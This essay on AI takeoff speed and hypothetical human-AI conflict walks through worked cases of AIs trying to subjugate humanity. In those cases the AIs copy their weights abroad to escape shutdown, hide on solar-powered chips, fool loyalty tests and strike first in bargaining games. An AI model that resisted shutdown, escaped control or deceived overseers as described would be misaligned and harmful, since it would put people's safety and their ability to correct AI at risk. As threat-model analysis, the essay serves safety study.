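The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which AIs that can do AI research make better AIs, which then do better research. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". New chips take years to design and manufacture, so the fastest version of the loop would improve only the software. Eth and Davidson (2025) analysed that version in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation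 Forethought. They assume that AIs can do every task in AI research and that the amount of hardware stays constant.

Their simplest model measures research in papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. Further improvements are harder to find. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, two AIs need three months to write them, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only 3 papers, two AIs finish in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Efficiency in the model would then become infinite after eight months, though in reality some physical limit would stop the growth before then.

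So the loop accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson express this as

r = doublings of software / doublings of all research done so far

and the loop accelerates when r is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of the research total more than doubles the software. An improvement in ability counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many AIs would. With r known, the time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is

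time ratio = 2^(1/r) / 2

because the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research, and twice as much AI labour is available to do it. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Each doubling takes | First five doublings (days) | Improvement after 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 32-fold |
| 1 | as long as the last | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | about 1,000-fold |
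| 3 | 0.63 times as long as the last | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | unlimited from about day 82 |

Even the top row is fast. Eth and Davidson think that a 30-fold improvement in a year is roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress, including the growth in hardware. So an AI might move past human level within a year or two even if it failed to set off an explosion. The speed of the first doubling could matter as much as r. They estimate that software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, and guess that a huge workforce of automated researchers could cut this to a month or two.

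Epoch AI's central estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards for improvements that these figures leave out, such as better ways of prompting a finished model, and estimate r at roughly 1 to 4.

Whether r exceeds 1 does not determine how far the explosion would go, so Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also account for the distance to the limits of what software can do on fixed hardware. If the first human-level AI were already close to those limits, r would soon fall below 1 and the explosion would be short. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this, since people are the first animals clever enough to do science and probably not the cleverest that could exist.

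### Why the loop might stall

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up everything else, and physical resources run out. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained explosive growth a strong assumption. They add that growth in finite systems usually slows long before it becomes infinite and follows an S-shaped curve.

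Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 20 times over that period, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, so r is about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar values for hardware. So r can be high even when diminishing returns look severe. Progress in chips didn't become explosive, because people did the research and better chips don't increase the number of people.

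A more serious objection is that researchers need computers to test their ideas, and all the estimates of r come from years when they were getting more computers. If that growth accounted for half the progress in image recognition, r would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, and the loop would slow down instead of accelerating.

Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. Small experiments can help too, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment started and stop it as soon as the result was clear. These are good replies as long as small models resemble large ones. Eth and Davidson concede that if the best AIs had abilities that small models lacked, studying them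 would take experiments that use a lot of computing power.

Training also takes time. If each new generation needed a 100-day training run, there could be only three or four generations a year, however brilliant the researchers were. Doubling the efficiency of training would let an AI company train an equally good model in 50 days or a better one in 100, but it couldn't get the full benefit of both. Some improvements, such as better tools or memory for an existing model, don't need a new training run. The scores on unfamiliar games in the section on learning suggest that such changes can help a lot.

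In a war, research would also compete with fighting for chips, since chips running experiments could not fly drones or break into networks. The AI side could lose its largest training sites to attack. A takeoff that would take a year in peacetime might therefore take much longer.

### Growth without a feedback loop

AI could leave human level without automated research, because three ordinary trends already raise its effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold:

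1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to a factor of 10 per year. If that rate continued, effective compute would grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade and by a factor of 10 billion after ten years.

Investment can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long, because it would soon exceed the world's income. Even without that growth, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of running the same AI about fourfold a year. At that rate, a computing job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

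At that rate, many of the human side's leads would disappear in a few years. In the section on energy, an AI that needed 8 million tokens to do a day's work used 25 times as much energy as a human brain. With a fourfold improvement each year, the time needed to close the gap is

log 25 / log 4 ≈ 2.3 years

But the fourfold figure is for cost, and energy use could fall more slowly, because chips can get cheaper without using less electricity per operation. If only the algorithms improved, the same gap would take 2.9 years to close. Some estimates of algorithmic progress are nearer sixfold a year, though, which with better chips would make the combined improvement ninefold a year.

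| Yearly improvement | 25-fold gap closes in | 100-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.9 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 4-fold | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 9-fold | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |

The table assumes that the AI keeps doing the same work in the same way. Companies often use the savings for larger models and longer reasoning instead, and Genewein and colleagues expect this especially where opponents compete, as in computer security. An AI at war might therefore become smarter without using less energy.

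Factories and robots don't improve at this rate. A better algorithm can reach every data centre within hours, but builders still have to pour concrete and suppliers have to cut gears. Robots that build robots would speed this up. As a made-up example, suppose that building one robot, including its share of the mines and factories behind it, takes 5,000 hours of labour, and that each robot works 6,000 hours a year. Each robot could then build another in ten months. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million would take ten doublings, or more than eight years. If a cleverer AI cut the labour by four fifths, this growth would still take about 20 months, and the AI would have to protect the mines, roads and power stations throughout.

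### Brain efficiency and sudden leaps

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that a sudden leap is unlikely because brains are already very efficient. Cannell disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI rewrites its own code, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient than a brain, invents tiny self-copying machines and kills everyone within days or even hours. This scenario requires enormous room for improvement over biology. Cannell thinks there is little, because brains, on the estimates covered earlier, work near the physical limits of conventional computing. He also thinks the tiny machines could not improve much on living cells, which already copy DNA with close to the minimum possible energy.

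Cannell makes a similar argument about software. The human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and Cannell attributes most of the difference between people and other primates to about ten times as much training, from a brain three times the size and a childhood three times as long. If intelligence comes from a simple learning method and a great deal of computation, an AI can't become far more intelligent overnight by rewriting its own code, because it needs more training. Cannell predicted that human-level AI would need about as much training as GPT-4 and that superintelligence would need far more.

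The first half of that prediction has held up fairly well. By Kaplan's figure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took at most about three times as much training as Davidson assumed for GPT-4. But they are far more capable than GPT-4, so much of the improvement must have come from better algorithms and data. That suggests software had more room to improve than Cannell's argument implies.

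The tenfold figure is also a problem for Cannell's side. If ten times as much training separates people from other primates, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, a gap of that size might open every year. Cannell would presumably answer that language made the difference and that a species can acquire language only once.

Readers of the post, including the one who imagined a factory-sized brain, mostly objected that an AI doesn't have to be efficient. One pointed out that Cannell's conclusion about speed holds only for an AI on hardware equivalent to a brain, whereas AI companies can keep adding hardware. The same reader said Cannell had accepted that energy would not tightly constrain the first human-level AIs, though it would become a growing share of their cost. The reader also proposed other measures of efficiency, such as how many brain-sized minds a side can produce in a year,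 on which people do very badly.

Cannell's own figures support the objection. They imply that one nuclear reactor could power 100,000 brain-like minds, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person.

A narrower claim still holds, and it seems useful for the human side. If AI can improve greatly only by using more hardware and energy, takeoff will involve construction sites and power lines that people can see and attack. Cannell expects AIs that want power to pursue it covertly and gradually, partly because people would remain valuable as "highly efficient general purpose robots". People would then have time to respond, but they could still lose the conflict.

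### The slow speed of neurons

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light in an optical fibre travels about 300 kilometres in that time, so a digital mind could be spread over a small country without longer signal delays than a brain has.

Chips also switch about a million times faster than neurons, but that doesn't mean AI could think a million times faster than people. A single step of thought takes a chip a huge number of cycles, most of which it spends moving and multiplying the model's weights. Dean's example of a fast copy produced 1,350 tokens a second, against about 10 for human thought. At 135 times human speed, a year of thinking takes less than three days. Some writers do infer a million-fold speedup from the switching speed, which would fit a million years of research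 into one year and make human level a very brief stage.

That is far short of a million, but it would still be a large advantage, even without any increase in intelligence. An office worker who had three days to consider every sentence of a negotiation would be a formidable opponent. Speed helps much less when the next step depends on the physical world, such as waiting for a lorry to arrive.

### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

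AI now does a substantial part of AI research. In November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish tasks from its researchers without human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

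Neither figure measures acceleration. The researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the increase may come from choosing tasks that suit the agents. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A company could automate all its monitoring without getting good ideas any sooner.

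Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if half of a researcher's work isn't coding and can't be sped up, even instant coding can at most double the output. OpenAI's researchers still do most of their non-coding work themselves. Those interviewed complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" of staying ahead in ideas.

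Agents' activity has grown much faster than their success. The median researcher used $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October, which fits Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warned that progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such numbers, because the tasks hardest to automate become bottlenecks, and computing power may too. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

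More direct evidence comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

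The estimate falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models, and different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the most important part of the argument.

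If research everywhere went twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain in algorithms would become ninefold (3 × 3), and the 25-fold energy gap would close in a year and a half. Some observers expect a much larger speedup. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that, by a naive extrapolation, AIs that fully improve themselves are less than a year away.

The writer Ramez Naam reads the same autumn's data very differently. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections from those measurements with real work inside OpenAI. For an 80% success rate, the projection for September was 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure from OpenAI's own tasks, which was therefore about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure has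 been growing much more slowly than forecast.

Naam and METR could both be right. A researcher can get a lot of help from an agent that often fails, because checking a result usually takes less time than producing it, and a failed attempt wastes only some computing. So research could speed up well before agents are reliable. Unreliability would matter far more in a war, because an agent that failed at one task in five while running a power station would soon lose the station.

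The evidence as of late 2026 therefore suggests that a moderate acceleration has already begun, but it doesn't settle whether r is above 1. To find out, researchers would need to see whether the pace keeps rising when the supply of chips stops growing, and no AI company has been in that position.

### What could hold AI near human level

A deliberate pause could keep an AI at human level for longer. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. But a partial pause can shift computing power to other models instead of reducing its use. Last August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and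 reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of what this freed, so the total hardly changed.

A pause that covered every model at every company would work better, but rivals would have to trust each other or inspect each other's data centres. It would also have to begin before the conflict, because once an AI controlled its own chips, people could stop its research only by taking or destroying the chips.

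A supply shock would be harder to evade. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a blockade, a war or a severe earthquake there could cut production for years. Growth in effective compute would then depend on algorithms alone, and would drop from tenfold to threefold a year. Some old chips would also fail. If a quarter of them failed each year, as in the rough estimate in the section on energy, the growth would be

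3 × 0.75 = 2.25

per year. Even that might be too high, because better algorithms come partly from experiments on new chips. Still, it would double effective compute about every ten months, so a shortage of chips would slow takeoff without stopping it.

The last possibility is a technical plateau. Genewein and colleagues say current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. Developers could run out of good training data, although AIs may be able to generate more by practising in simulations. Or each further step in ability might take ten times as much computing power as the last. On present trends, ability would then rise by only one step a year, and more slowly once investment levelled off.

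A plateau in ability would not stop the number of AIs from growing, however. If running costs kept falling fourfold a year, a budget that paid for 480,000 human-equivalent workers would pay for about 31 million after three years. People might then face 64 times as many opponents, even if none had become any cleverer. A pause that also limited the number of chips would be much safer for humans than a plateau in ability alone.

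An AI might choose not to make itself smarter, because a smarter successor might not share its goals. People face much the same problem with AI. The AI might wait at least until it could check what a successor would want. If it were losing a war, though, it would have less to lose by taking the risk.

### The effect on each human advantage

Takeoff would erode the brain's lead in energy efficiency in perhaps two to four years at ordinary rates of progress, or in months if AI sped up progress by improving its own software. AI would depend on electricity for much longer, because even a very efficient AI stops without power. But a more efficient AI could keep running on a few solar panels and some hidden chips, so cutting off its power supply would become less effective each year.

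Humans would also quickly lose their lead in learning where it depends on software. The best models already match people at unfamiliar puzzle games, and storing new knowledge in the weights, the remaining problem, is the sort of problem automated researchers would work on. Takeoff would not shorten experiments that have to run in real time, though a superintelligent AI would probably predict their results better.

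The human body would remain an advantage longest. Better control software could make existing robots much more useful within months, but building enough robots to replace human labour would take years. An AI might shorten that time by persuading people to build them. After takeoff, people could still heal, eat local food and reproduce without factories, but these abilities would protect them less against a more capable enemy.

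Humans' advantage from inherited priors would probably shrink slowly. An AI could soon learn any skill it could practise in a realistic simulation, including much of seeing and moving. Learning to judge when an opponent is bluffing, or when to give up, would take longer because the written record of real crises is so limited. An AI well above human level might work much of this out from first principles, without needing the evolutionary experience it lacked.

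## Judging particular conflicts: three worked cases

Nobody can say in general who would win a war between humans and AI, because the answer depends on the circumstances. A useful forecast has to specify at least six things: how many copies of the AI are running, who controls their electricity and chips, how many robots they can use, how long the fighting lasts, what each side wants, and whether other AIs help the humans.

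The easiest factor to overlook is what each side wants. A side that only wants to survive can hide. An AI might store its weights on a few disks, and people might move out of the cities. To deny the enemy a victory, a side must also be able to keep hurting it, for instance by cutting power lines faster than the enemy can repair them. A conqueror has to protect its own supplies, break the other side's resistance and hold territory for years. The Taliban could not defeat the American army in open battle, but they only needed to last until it left.

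The three cases below are hypothetical. In each, the AIs share a goal of subjugating humanity, and humans want to shut them down. The AIs stay near human level throughout, and no other AIs help the humans.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1, on 100 chips | 5 million | 300 million |
| Who runs the power and chips | Humans, who know where the AI is | Humans, at many sites | Mostly AIs |
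| Robots | None | 2026 numbers | 30 million |
| People the AI side needs | A few technicians | Tens of millions | Thousands |
| Likely duration | Hours or days | Weeks or months | Years |
| Human advantages that still count | Bodies, energy | Bodies, energy | Bodies, but only for survival |
| Human advantages the AI side outweighs | None | Most of learning | Energy, learning, most physical work |
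| Likely result | Humans prevail | Humans prevail at great cost | AI prevails |
| One change that could reverse it | Nobody notices the AI in time | A large country helps the AIs | Most AIs stay loyal to humans |

### Case A: one AI on 100 chips

If each chip draws 1,000 watts, 100 chips need 100 kilowatts, or at least 120 with cooling. That is about as much as a hundred American homes use. The chips fit in one room, and people who know where they are can disconnect them, so the AI's best chance is to persuade those people not to.

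Bodies decide this case, because somebody has to go to the building and cut the power. The AI's energy use also matters. If it could run on 20 watts, as a brain does, it could hide in a laptop, and people might have to search a billion of them. It needs 6,000 times that power, so it has far fewer places to hide.

The number of copies hardly matters here. Epoch AI roughly estimates that one chip could run 15 human-equivalent workers, so the same hardware might run 1,500 workers instead of one, but people could disconnect all of them with the same switch.

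The result could change if nobody noticed the AI in time. Copying 800 gigabytes of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than two hours. Once copies were running in several countries, switching off the original would achieve little. The AI would still have to grow before it could conquer anything, but humans could no longer win easily.

Officials might well respond too slowly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation. Current and former officials, along with policy analysts, played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players didn't learn until a week later, in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and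 had spread around the world.

The players wanted to prepare for a fight over Taiwan if the attacker was China, but to work with China immediately to lock down computer networks if it was a rogue AI. They thought it would be very difficult to do both.

### Case B: millions of copies in an economy that people run

Five million copies is a modest number, since Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models. In this case the copies already work in banks, hospitals, offices and armies. If they all rebelled on the same day, they could probably do terrible damage to anything connected to a network.

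But the AIs could not replace the people who keep them running. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. Suppose the number is 30 million and the AIs control 60,000 humanoid robots, about a year's output if recent growth has continued. Each robot would have to do the work of 500 people, though current robots can't reliably load a dishwasher.

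Killing everyone would therefore be a form of suicide, as AI Impacts argues. The AIs might hope to learn the missing skills afterwards, but their survival would then depend on work they had never done. They could rehearse first by running their own power grid or chip factory, though people would be much more likely to notice that than a secret plan. A patient AI might get by for a while on graphics cards and solar panels taken from empty houses, but it would still need robots to find, move and install them, and in this case it has very few.

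Humans would probably win because they could cut the power, stop work and enter the data centres. Their brains would also keep working through a blackout that stopped the AI's copies. Their ability to learn would help them much less, because AIs learn quickly in computer networks, where much of the early fighting would take place.

The RAND exercises are a reason to doubt this verdict. In all four, players questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, and they didn't know which to disconnect first. Private companies own most of these machines, and many robots come from abroad. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread as far as the scenario assumed.

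Each exercise lasted two hours and ended after two turns, so the exercises couldn't show who would eventually have won. They are better evidence that the government was unprepared in 2025. An unprepared government could still switch off nearly everything, but that would endanger its own cities within days. A human victory in this case could easily kill millions of people.

If a large country sided with the AIs, it could supply the workers they lack and protect their data centres. Karnofsky considers this kind of deal in his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He thinks the AIs' headquarters could become dangerous enough that other countries would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. The other countries might also be unsure how serious the threat was until it was too late.

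### Case C: AIs that run most of the industry

In case C, the AIs have about three robots for every two human soldiers. Many of the robots would be busy in mines, factories and power stations, but the AIs could still hold the ports and the best farmland, and wait for hungry cities to surrender.

Some people would probably survive in remote places for a long time, but few could threaten the AIs' supplies. The brain's low energy use would no longer help much, because the AIs would control the electricity.

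Nobody knows how soon this case could arise. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AIs able to survive and multiply without any humans were more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years. Much of the disagreement is about awkward physical jobs. Lee expects robots to do 99% of many jobs, with people still needed on site for the last 1%, for example at a mine in Chile that supplies metal the AIs need.

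Case C doesn't require complete independence, though. Cotra points out that if the AIs needed only a few thousand people, they could rely on volunteers or on people they had threatened. Lee doubts that so few would be enough.

People would have a much better chance of stopping the AIs before this industry existed. According to the forum essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, the AI side would need robot-run industry about as large as the world economy, and would be most vulnerable while building it. The essay suggests building it might take about a year, with chip factories the hardest part. That seems very fast, given how long people take to build one chip factory.

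### When other AIs help the humans

If four fifths of the copies in case C stayed loyal to humans and kept control of their share of the robots, humans would probably win, but mostly because of the loyal AIs rather than human biology.

Loyal AIs could also make a large difference in case B, though humans would hardly need their help in case A. These AIs could search networks for rebel copies faster than people can and help identify which machines to shut down. That would address the weakness that worried the RAND players most.

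The difficulty is knowing which AIs are loyal. Karnofsky compares an AI revolt to a civil war, in which people who have caused little trouble for years start fighting as soon as they see a chance to win together. Good behaviour in peacetime would therefore be weak evidence of loyalty.

As a made-up example, suppose 90% of the 5 million copies in case B are loyal, and a test judges each copy correctly 95% of the time. If humans keep only the copies that pass, they keep about 4.3 million loyal copies and 25,000 rebels. That might be tolerable if the rebels had no access to weapons or power stations. But if the rebels all have the same weights, a trick that gets one through the test may get all 500,000 through.

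Goldstein suggests making AIs with many different designs, so that they would find it harder to organise against people. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's example of one man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty because the mob can't coordinate. Goldstein also proposes giving AIs some rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries and not with other AIs. Both measures would have to be in place well before a conflict.

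### How hard complete victory would be

A separate 2025 RAND study examined whether AI could kill every human. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American that the team hypothesized that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. The team asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to try.

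Vermeer considers whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and spread out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would then have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. Very powerful greenhouse gases could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organise their production on an industrial scale and keep it secret.

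The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND study's more cautious conclusions. The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They couldn't determine whether disease was a likely extinction threat, but couldn't rule it out. They considered heating the planet a true extinction threat, but found it unclear how AI would help cause it. They also warned that an attacker could combine methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

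According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of causing it
- control of key physical systems
- the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance

The single AI in case A would lack the other three even if it had the right goal. The AIs in case B might have everything except the ability to run without people. RAND expects that once a disease had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AIs in case C come close to having all four, but they would still have to replace the last few thousand workers.

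But an AI could win without killing everyone. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered to Germany after five days of fighting, with more than 99.9% of its people still alive. The RAND study is therefore good evidence that some humans would survive a war with AI, but weak evidence that humanity would keep control of its future.

### Would the two sides fight at all?

War would destroy things that both sides want. Goldstein therefore uses the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, to ask why they wouldn't settle instead. In the model, two sides compete for a fixed pot of resources worth 1. The winner of a war takes the whole pot, but the fighting destroys part of it, so for each side

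value of war = chance of winning × fraction of the pot left

If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to each. Both sides would therefore prefer to war any settlement that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 of the pot and the humans the rest.

Bargaining can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. If war would destroy 20% of the pot and each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the pot from war. Together they would demand at least 112% of the pot, so no settlement satisfies both. Overconfidence matters less when war is more destructive. If war would destroy more than half the pot, both sides would gain from some settlement even if each was certain of victory.

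Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war against each other. There has never been such a war, and nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning one. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff. Many people may assume that AIs will always be obedient, and so see no need to bargain with them.

Even if both sides agree on the odds, the AI may be unable to promise that it won't demand more when it gets stronger. Suppose a new pot becomes available each year for ten years, and a war in the first year would settle who gets all ten, with 20% of each lost. The AI's chance of winning is 30% in the first year and 80% after that.

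If humans fight at once, they expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year, or 5.6 in total. If they wait, the AI can insist on at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year from the second year on, which leaves them at most 0.36. Even if the AI gave them everything in the first year, their total would be

1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24

So humans would do better to attack immediately, and an AI that foresaw this might strike first. This problem would be severe during a fast takeoff. Goldstein adds that some disputes, such as whether people may keep an off-switch or whether an AI may improve itself, have no obvious compromise because any concession makes one side weaker in the next dispute.

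If a war did start, it could be hard to limit. Human enemies often keep to limits that both recognise, such as sparing cities or not using nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to do the same. AIs may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

Goldstein illustrates this with another game, in which restraint by both sides is worth 0.4 to each and total war is worth 0.1 to each. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

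His remedies include better measurement of what AIs can do, limits on how fast they improve, trade, and a separate territory for AIs (he suggests Antarctica). Limits on improvement would address the most serious problem, but they would be much easier to impose before AIs were strong enough to resist.

### The argument from coexistence

*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Brennan-Marquez's entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, is more optimistic. It argues from evolutionary biology that powerful rivals rarely destroy or subjugate one another, and usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and hunt rodents, which are easier to catch when the monkeys are around.

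Fighting to the end also takes more resources, since a desperate enemy tends to fight harder. An AI more capable than people could kill them more easily, but it could also avoid them or work with them more easily. Brennan-Marquez therefore sees no reason to think that greater ability alone would make catastrophe more likely.

The comparison with other species probably makes coexistence look too easy. Most species that live alongside people have never competed with them for anything important, and those that did have often fared badly. Brennan-Marquez accepts that indifference can also kill, as it has killed many rainforest animals whose habitat people wanted for other uses.

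Cooperation also becomes less secure when one side stops needing the other. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, when farms and cities still depended on them. By 1960, tractors and lorries had replaced them, and the number had fallen to about 3 million without any conflict.

The bargaining model gives a similar result. In case B, war would destroy much of what the AIs need, so they would have good reason to accept a settlement. In case C, if the AIs have a 90% chance of winning and war destroys only 5% of the pot, war is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the pot to them, so humans could get at most 0.145 in a settlement. That might still be enough for people to live well, but they would depend on the AIs to keep honouring the deal.

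### Common errors in judging such conflicts

A fair comparison includes only the AIs and people who can act, and whatever they need to keep acting. Comparing one AI with the whole of humanity is reasonable only in a situation like case A. In other situations, it is just as misleading as counting all 8 billion people as soldiers, or counting every AI copy as a fighter while ignoring the people who supply its electricity.

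Another error is to assume that the more efficient side is stronger. If a day's work takes an AI 4 kilowatt-hours, one of the higher estimates in the section on energy, the 300 million copies in case C would use an average of 50 gigawatts. The same number of human brains would use 6 gigawatts. The brains would be about eight times as efficient, but the AIs' extra power would be little more than 1% of the world's electricity.

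Using year-old figures can also reverse a verdict. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, so a forecast using last year's price could underestimate how much AI work a budget buys by a factor of 13. Production of humanoid robots has recently been growing about fourfold a year. Human bodies and power stations change much more slowly, so a forecast based entirely on old figures will usually overstate the human side's strength.
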